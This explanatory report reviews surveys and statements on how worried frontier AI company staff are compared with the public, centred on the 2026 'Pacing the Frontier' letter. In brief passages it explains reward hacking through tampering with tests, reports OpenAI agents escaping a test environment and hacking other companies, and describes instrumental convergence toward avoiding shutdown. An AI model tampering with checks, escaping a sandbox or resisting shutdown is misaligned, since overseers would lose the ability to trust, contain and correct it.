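# How worried AI company staff are about advanced AI, and whether rival companies and governments can coordinate on safety

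## What is being claimed about AI company staff?

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are software that learns from very large amounts of data and can then write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. There are few such companies, partly because the models are expensive to develop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

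People who run or work at AI companies have warned for years that advanced AI could do enormous harm. The popular belief that has formed around these warnings is that staff fear advanced AI more than the public does, say so mostly in private, and would slow down if their rivals did. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of the people building it worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. The Singju Post (2025) gave a darker version when it introduced an interview with Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, as a warning about chief executives who privately accept a serious risk of extinction and publicly sell "only abundance and hype". Carson (2026), president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in *The people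 building the most powerful AI* that Congress can hardly put off regulation now that the warnings come from lab researchers and chief executives.

### The companies and the people in them

There is no agreed list of frontier AI companies. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the industry, planned an anonymous survey open to staff at six: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. All six are American or American-owned. Outsiders know much less about staff at Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) cites Reuters reporting that Beijing told one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, not to speak to the media without approval. Silence from DeepSeek's employees is therefore weak evidence about what they think.

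The companies also differ greatly in size. Google's parent, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees in 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). OpenAI has roughly 4,500, according to Palazzolo, who maintains an organisation chart of the company for The Information, a technology news site. A hundred employees signing an open letter would therefore be about 2% of OpenAI's staff but only 0.05% of Alphabet's. Most Alphabet employees are not involved in training frontier models.

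Even at a company that works almost entirely on AI, staff do very different jobs. Capability researchers work out how to make models more capable. Safety researchers study whether models behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities and look for ways to supervise them. Executives decide what to train, what to release and what to tell investors and governments. The company also employs product engineers, sales staff, lawyers and recruiters. This group is growing. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 employees by hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales.

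Job titles only partly show what kind of work someone does. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by more than 1,100 employees, include a chief executive, several chief scientists and a "Director of Alignment and Risk". Others give their title as "Member of Technical Staff", which could mean capability work, safety work or both. The distinction matters because someone who thinks AI could escape human control has a reason to apply for a safety post, so a finding about safety researchers probably overstates how worried sales staff are. Executives within the same corporate group can also differ. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews and that Google's leaders did not.

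The views of AI company staff matter to outsiders partly because of the access staff have. Labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, as VandeHei and Allen point out, and have early training data on future models months ahead. Staff could also influence what their employers do, since a company cannot train a model without people willing to train it. Their formal power is smaller. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock market listing, provides for a special class of employee shares that can vote only on "certain limited matters", while a company owned by the co-founders is to hold 50.1% of the votes on most questions put to stockholders.

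There are also reasons to discount staff opinion. Insiders have the clearest view of how fast AI is advancing but also "the strongest incentives to keep the race going", in the words of Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Some critics see talk of catastrophe as marketing for a powerful product. Even sincere concern may change nothing, since *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, as the title of a post on the discussion site LessWrong puts it.

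### How developers build the models, and what could go wrong

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the word or fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model still predicts text, and is one quantity that a shared limit might cap.

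Reinforcement learning follows initial training. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a grader scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Bengio and colleagues reported that improvements increasingly came from work after initial training, although more computing power in initial training still helped. Companies that agreed to limit only one stage could therefore keep advancing through the other.

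A score stands in for what people want. If the grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, a model that tampers with the tests earns the same reward as one that writes a good program. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, can fail in this way.

Much of the recent worry concerns automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. An engineer who has a model write and run an experiment is already doing this in a modest form. Recursive self-improvement goes further, with each AI system building a more capable successor under little or no human direction. The fear is that people would not have enough time to test one system before the next arrives. Companies are also aiming for recursive self-improvement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as making it the core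 of Anthropic's business plan.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without necessarily stopping. It can range from a modest speed limit to a near halt, and a person can favour one end and oppose the other. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the tools to pace automated AI development, which is different from asking anyone to start using them.

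Staff and the public mainly fear loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Human extinction is the extreme case. Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, such as running scams, breaking into computer networks or developing biological weapons. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make misuse harder to prevent because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. Economic disruption means lost jobs and lower wages if AI takes over a large share of office work, though economists disagree about how far new jobs would make up for the losses.

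These risks call for different remedies. A perfectly aligned model could still put translators out of work, and one that always obeys its user would help a criminal commit crimes. Slower progress would give people more time to deal with all three risks, but workers would still need retraining, and models that people had already downloaded would stay on their computers.

### Four separate claims

The popular belief runs together four claims:

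1. Staff worry more about advanced AI than the public does.
2. Staff worry more than they say in public.
3. Staff would coordinate with rival companies on safety, including by slowing down together.
4. Staff would accept government rules, or actively want them.

Comparing AI company staff with the public requires asking both groups the same question at about the same time. Researchers have more often surveyed AI experts in general than company staff. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of over 5,000 members of the US public and over 1,000 people who had published on AI. These experts may work at a frontier company, but they may just as well work at a university or a hospital, so their answers are only indirect evidence about company staff.

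The claim that staff hold back in public compares the same people in two settings. Private concern here means worry that a person holds, or voices to colleagues, but does not state publicly under their own name. Such concern can still be recorded. TIME, for example, described a report containing excerpts of concerns that lab employees had shared privately with its authors. The excerpts did not name the employees or their companies. Whether staff hold back is a separate question from whether they are more worried than the public. If everyone at a lab signed a dire warning and meant it, they might well be more worried than the public, but they would not be hiding their concern.

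Willingness to coordinate is harder to test, because it is a claim about what people would do in circumstances that have not arisen. Game theorists call this kind of situation an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate, but only if it expects the others to cooperate too. A company's beliefs about its rivals therefore matter as much as what it wants. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Such declarations are hard to weigh because people can say "we would slow down if they did" without having to act on it while the others are not slowing down. Staff also do not make the decision,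 and may want an agreement that their executives reject. Executives disagree with one another too. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that several supported a coordinated slowdown, while other technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

Government rules go a step further than voluntary coordination. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved. Someone else might distrust any voluntary deal and want a law instead, because it would also bind rivals. The particular rule matters too. A duty to report accidents, an embedded evaluator (an outside examiner who works inside the company) and a cap on training are very different, and an employee who would welcome one may oppose another.

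### Four meanings of "worried"

Each of those claims also depends on what "worried" means. Surveys and news reports use that word, or similar ones, to mean at least four things.

The loosest claim is of general unease, meaning that a person feels more concerned than excited about AI, or expects it to do more harm than good. Pollsters can ask almost anyone about this, but the answers don't show whether a respondent is worried about, for example, human extinction or a nearby data centre raising their electricity bill.

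Worry can be stated more exactly as a probability. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Readers need both the outcome and the deadline to interpret that figure. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is far more alarming than a 10% chance of some unspecified catastrophe within a century, though people often quote the two as if they were comparable.

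Other researchers ask which risk worries people most. In a survey of AI researchers that Ananya Karanam of University College London helped to analyse, respondents named their biggest worry, and the analysts sorted nearly 4,000 replies by topic. One respondent said the worry was what bad actors, armies and profit-hungry corporations would do with AI, not a rogue superintelligence. Such answers don't show how likely respondents think the risk they named is, or how much they worry overall.

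Finally, some claims are about support for a policy. *New Survey*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, asked experts, including lab staff, to rate their agreement with proposed safety practices on a scale from −2 to 2. A person can agree strongly with a precaution against something they consider very unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fire.

An invented example shows how loosely a person's feelings about AI, risk estimates, greatest worry and policy views can be connected. Ruth and Karl work at the same lab. Ruth trains models and loves the work. She expects AI to cure diseases and is far more excited than uneasy, yet she sees a 10% chance that humans will permanently lose control of AI within twenty years. She names misuse as her greatest worry because she expects it sooner. She would support a law requiring government approval before each major release. Karl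 sells the company's products to banks. AI makes him uneasy, though he finds it hard to explain why. He puts the chance of losing control at 1%, but names it as his greatest worry because he thinks it is the only disaster nobody could undo. He opposes the approval law because he thinks foreign rivals would take over the market.

Whether Karl or Ruth is more worried depends on the measure. Karl feels more general unease, but Ruth thinks disaster is ten times as likely as Karl does. A survey that counted how many people rank loss of control first would include Karl and leave out Ruth, and a poll about the law would do the opposite. Each person's answers are consistent, because Ruth can expect great benefits and still see a serious chance of disaster, and Karl can fear an outcome without trusting the government to prevent it.

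*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 and separately recorded how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were in that judgement, and how much priority they would give to reducing it. Averages can still mislead, because a group may contain people who combine their concerns in different ways. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) raises this problem about most research on public attitudes to AI. For example, a lab made up of equal numbers of Ruths and Karls would report an average probability of 5.5%, which none of its staff would believe.

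## Do surveys show that people who build AI worry more than the public?

Surveys mostly show the opposite. AI researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public is, and fewer of them think its risks outweigh its benefits. But they rate a serious AI accident or attack as more likely than the public does, so the answer depends on what "worry" means. No published survey appears to have sampled frontier company staff as a population, and most of the researchers who answer surveys work elsewhere.

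### What researchers name as their greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL), is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team identified 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, an online repository, between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, picked at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 replies. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China.

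The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe, and 4.0% named alignment or human control of AI.

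O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers come from how people use it. But their categories make fear of powerful AI look somewhat rarer than it was, because they split it five ways: existential risk, alignment, "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" fears (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). These add up to 12% of answers, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one category. Combining malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use in the same way gives nearly 25%, so researchers were still about twice as likely to mention harm from how people use AI.

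Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that the 3% share was about the same among academic and industry researchers. Industry researchers were slightly more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%). They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits poorly with the popular belief that people who build AI worry more than the public. However, "industry" here covers any company, and only a small share of industry researchers work at frontier labs.

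### Hope and unease

The UCL team asked AI researchers questions from two 2023 surveys of the British public, one by the Office for National Statistics and one by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, and compared the answers. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

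Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. When they picked from a list, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. After that, the public chose worse customer service, while researchers chose reduced social interaction. Researchers seem to see much the same dangers as the public but expect more benefit.

This comparison is rough because the researchers came from around the world, while the public sample was British adults who answered a year earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues found that their UK-based respondents did not differ much from the others, but they still warned against reading the figures too precisely.

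In the Pew Research Center's 2024 survey of US experts and the US public, the experts were much more optimistic about AI, particularly its effects on medical care, education and the economy, according to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. O'Donovan and colleagues report that both groups wanted more regulation.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked them about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts expected a positive impact, compared with 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, were the most hopeful, at 69.8%.

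*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* also contains a smaller survey from 2025, in which 83% of the public and 46% of AI practitioners thought AI's present impact on society was negative. For the longer term, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative impact. The survey included only 76 practitioners, so their five-point increase amounts to about four people. The researchers recruited through university email lists, social media and a website where people swap survey responses, and 30% of the respondents they counted as the public worked in technology.

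The 46% figure and the UCL survey's 9% are far apart, even though both describe people who work on AI. Part of the gap must come from the wording, since one question was about AI's current effect and the other was about its overall balance of risks and benefits. Recruitment probably explains some of the rest. This difference between two groups of AI specialists is larger than the difference between specialists and the public in most of these surveys, so the exact size of any expert–public gap deserves little weight, though its direction is much more consistent.

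### The odds of a disaster

A survey of the same Forecasting Research Institute panel a few weeks later produced very different results. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, while the public said 35%, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

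A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which the UCL team summarises, found that about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe far larger than 50 deaths, in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

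The best-known estimates of extinction risk come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 results appear to be the latest published. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon". In 2023 she invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part.

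Each respondent received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. One version asked about future AI advances in general, another about the next 100 years, and a third about people being unable to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. A separate question asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Grace (2023) reported that the median respondent in the 2022 survey put 5% on "extremely bad".

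These figures do not conflict with UCL's 3%, which is a share of people and not a probability. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the greatest worry.

### How far wording and non-response distort the numbers

Critics have criticized the AI Impacts questions since they first drew wide attention. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part because many questions were written from the perspective of someone already worried about extinction. Some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part, objecting that the questions asked for the odds of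 extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed to funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival.

Grace replies that people often assumed nobody who worked in AI took the risk of extinction seriously, and that only a survey could show otherwise. She notes that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. She says that money for such work has been easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone. She concedes that the forecasts are unreliable and that some respondents were probably thinking of disasters short of extinction.

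The wording of survey questions affects the answers. In 2022 the typical researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified loss of control, according to Fortune (2026). These estimates are inconsistent for the group as a whole, because extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction through AI and so cannot be more likely. Individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves, since AI Impacts randomly assigns the versions to different people. Mentioning a specific danger probably made it easier to imagine.

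A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect. Respondents who first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction odds nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that this undermines her results, arguing that somebody who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish which answer people would stand by after more thought.

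Non-response is the other big source of error. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 researchers are very worried about extinction, and that 30% of them answer a survey but only 10% of the others do. Six worried researchers and eight others would respond, so 43% of respondents would be very worried, compared with 20% of all researchers. The overall response rate would be 14%, about the same as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

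To guard against this, Grace described the topic in her invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as respondents overall, 5%. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the headline figure, though those who answered may still have differed in other ways from those who did not.

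UCL's survey is more exposed to this problem. Grace puts its response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because the UCL team counted the 7,595 people who began the survey and Grace apparently counted the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. By the same two counts, the rates for AI Impacts are 15% and 14%. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field. They also argue that surveys like Grace's treat researchers as fortune-tellers and hide their uncertainty and disagreement.

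### Whether unworried experts know the arguments

One explanation for why many researchers worry little is that they have never studied the case for concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

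The experts who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than rejecting it.

The evidence that reading more about AI safety would make sceptics worry is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, so the worry could have come first. Field tried to test the effect of information directly by having participants read one of four short articles, chosen at random.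 Their views hardly changed, though a single article is not much reading.

Field's survey also shows that a single headline figure can mislead. In it, 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. This fits UCL's finding about researchers in firms, but Field's industry group had only about 18 people.

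### The public in 2026

Americans have recently become more worried about AI. In March 2026, 55% told Quinnipiac University that AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53% in September. That month, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

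Other polls from the autumn had similar results. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity.

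Telling a pollster you are concerned about AI is different from worrying about it in daily life, as two polls from April 2023 illustrate. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. These numbers are too old to describe current opinion, but the distinction still applies. Quinnipiac's 73% probably includes many people who rarely think about AI.

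Like the researchers at UCL, the public is more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52% in the September Quinnipiac poll) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

Support for slowing down is broad, but the amount of slowing people want depends heavily on the choices pollsters offer. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a Data for Progress poll in which more than two-thirds of likely voters backed a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted to slow down and only 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm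 humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Evidently, many people who endorse a pause when it is the only proposal prefer something milder when they have the option.

These polls are not directly comparable with the older surveys of researchers, because UCL and AI Impacts questioned researchers before the public's mood changed, and researchers may have changed their minds since. The table therefore compares the two groups only where they answered similar questions at similar times, and marks the gaps.

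| Meaning of "worry" | People who work on AI | Public | Who worries more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unease: risks outweigh benefits (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 9% (worldwide, 2024) | 28% (UK, 2023) | Public |
| Unease: AI's impact on the US will be positive (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 57.5% | 42.0% | Public |
| Probability: an AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 62% | 35% | Experts |
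| Probability: extinction or similar (AI Impacts, 2023) | Median of 5% or 10% | No matching question | Unknown |
| Greatest worry: harms chosen from a list (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Disinformation, data use, cybercrime | The same three | Neither |
| Policy: more regulation (Pew, 2024) | In favour | In favour | Neither |
| Policy: stop or slow development (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) | No matching question | 77% | Unknown |

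### Why researchers are a poor stand-in for company staff

None of the "experts" in the table are a sample of frontier company staff. The closest thing to a staff survey is an anonymous one from AIWI, which has promised a report but does not appear to have published results. Its results will not show how worried staff are on average, because participants choose themselves and employees with something to report have the most reason to take part. Every question is also optional, and the survey mainly asks about raising concerns and the barriers to doing so.

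GovAI's survey on safety practices, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), drew on 51 leading experts from labs, universities and civil society. They were a selected group, and many did not work at a lab. The 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July 2026 were self-selected. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of what researchers and the public believe about AI consciousness, recommends surveying the developers of frontier systems separately.

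A general survey could miss even a very large difference between lab staff and other researchers. If 100 of UCL's 3,718 answers came from frontier labs and 30 of those named existential risk, the other researchers would need to supply only 96 such answers to produce the overall figure of 3.4%. Lab staff would then be more than ten times as likely as the others to name existential risk.

Another problem is that UCL and AI Impacts both looked for people who had published papers, which leaves out most engineers, lawyers, sales staff and executives, as well as researchers whose employers keep their work secret. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this to get worse as companies take over more of the field.

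People's beliefs also affect whether they choose to work at a frontier lab. Several of the companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most mental work. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers thought AGI was inevitable. About 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable. If labs attract people who expect AGI, their staff may well be more worried about extinction than other researchers. But those who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and some of the most frightened researchers presumably refuse to work at a lab. Nobody has measured which of these opposing effects is stronger.

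Staff also have money at stake and see models before outsiders do, though that access may not make their forecasts better. An outside pollster could learn a good deal by asking a random sample of employees the Quinnipiac and Forecasting Research Institute questions. A company would have to share its staff list, and employees would have to trust that their answers would stay anonymous.

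## What have staff said under their own names?

Without a representative survey of frontier company staff, the most direct evidence of their views is what they have signed or posted publicly. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released the best-known early example, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers and public figures. The signatories did not ask any company or government to do anything specific.

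*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement of July 2026, is almost the reverse. Its signers never mention extinction, but they make a definite request of the US government. They are also nearly all company employees, whereas academics made up much of the 2023 list. And they write about automated AI research, which in 2023 was still mostly a prediction. (A 2024 letter, "A Right to Warn", dealt with employees' freedom to criticise their employers.)

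### What the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

The statement appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to a Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the statement was not a staff revolt, at least at that company.

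*Pacing the Frontier* is only a few sentences long. Its signers say that AI could make the future much better, but that this is not guaranteed. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They say nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They conclude that society may need the option to "buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.

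The signers say companies can't secure this time on their own, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. They ask only that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

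They do not describe these tools, say who would decide to use them, or name a level of danger that would justify using them. Lauren Deason, a machine learning engineer at Meta, signed but commented that the phrase about pacing needed "much more clarity".

The staff asked the US government for the means to slow AI development in case that became necessary, but some news reports made the request sound stronger. A CNN story in ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opened by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request accurately and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers: "they don't want a pause". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace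 AI*, also wrote that the letter was not a call to stop.

Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, drew the same distinction in a comment beside her signature. She called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. But she argued that nobody could invent it safely during a crisis, so work on it had to start beforehand.

The wording let people with very different views sign. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the choice of "pacing" over "pause" or "slowdown", and thought that leaving out the full extent of the danger had won more signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, objected to that omission. He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of their test environments,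 while some signers meant machines that wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible, but said this was deliberate and correct. Because of this ambiguity, a signature alone is a poor guide to how worried someone is.

### Who signed

The organisers launched the statement with 1,134 signatures, according to a copy of the list saved that evening. The number reached 1,224 within about a day. In early August the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324, and by then Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had signed. More than 85% of those 1,324 people had signed by launch day, so the organisers seem to have gathered most of their support by approaching people privately before the launch.

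Of the original 1,134 signers, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Nearly all of the remaining 18 came from smaller AI companies such as Thinking Machines, Inherent and Mistral, though Microsoft and Amazon employees signed too. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, the developer of Grok, was the only major American lab missing.

Outsiders cannot check the anonymous signatures, and neither Reuters nor Fortune reported how the organisers confirmed that signers worked where they said they did. The organisers did edit some entries by hand. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he signed with his real name and the organisers decided it would be "cooler" to list him as Roon.

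The signatories include senior people who direct the work that the statement is about. Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan, who is the company's chief science officer, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Altman and Hassabis, who both signed the 2023 statement, are not among the senior names at the top of the 2026 list.

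The signers also include non-scientists, such as recruiters, salespeople, an OpenAI lawyer, a network engineer at Meta and a content producer, so concern about the pace of AI clearly extends beyond the safety teams. The list is too uneven to show how opinion varies between jobs, and many signers gave no title.

Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that "at some point in the future" AI might be accelerating so fast that the world would need to pace it. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately reply.

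These endorsements affect how much readers can infer from the signatures. An Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with their chief executive, which took little courage and might even have helped their career. Signing was probably harder at Meta. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on the day the statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future in which a few companies and governments control AI. Anthropic may have had many more signatures partly because its leaders made signing easy.

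### What share of staff signed

The share of staff who signed depends on company headcounts, which are uncertain. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, took headcounts from LinkedIn on launch day. The table compares the signatures at launch with his headcounts and with two alternatives from company reporting.

| Company | Signatures at launch | Headcount | Share who signed |
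|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI | 330 | About 4,500 (organisation chart) | 7.3% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, Google DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Google | 191 | Nearly 200,000 (all of Alphabet, 2025) | 0.1% |

About 4% of staff at the three companies had signed, based on LinkedIn headcounts. Those headcounts include anyone who lists the company as their employer, which may include contractors and people who have left. One of the two figures for OpenAI is more than twice the other, perhaps partly because the company was hiring quickly. The Google DeepMind headcount leaves out signers elsewhere in the company, such as a security chief at Google Cloud, while the Alphabet headcount covers far too many people. The share at Anthropic is the most reliable, and even there roughly nine in ten employees did not sign.

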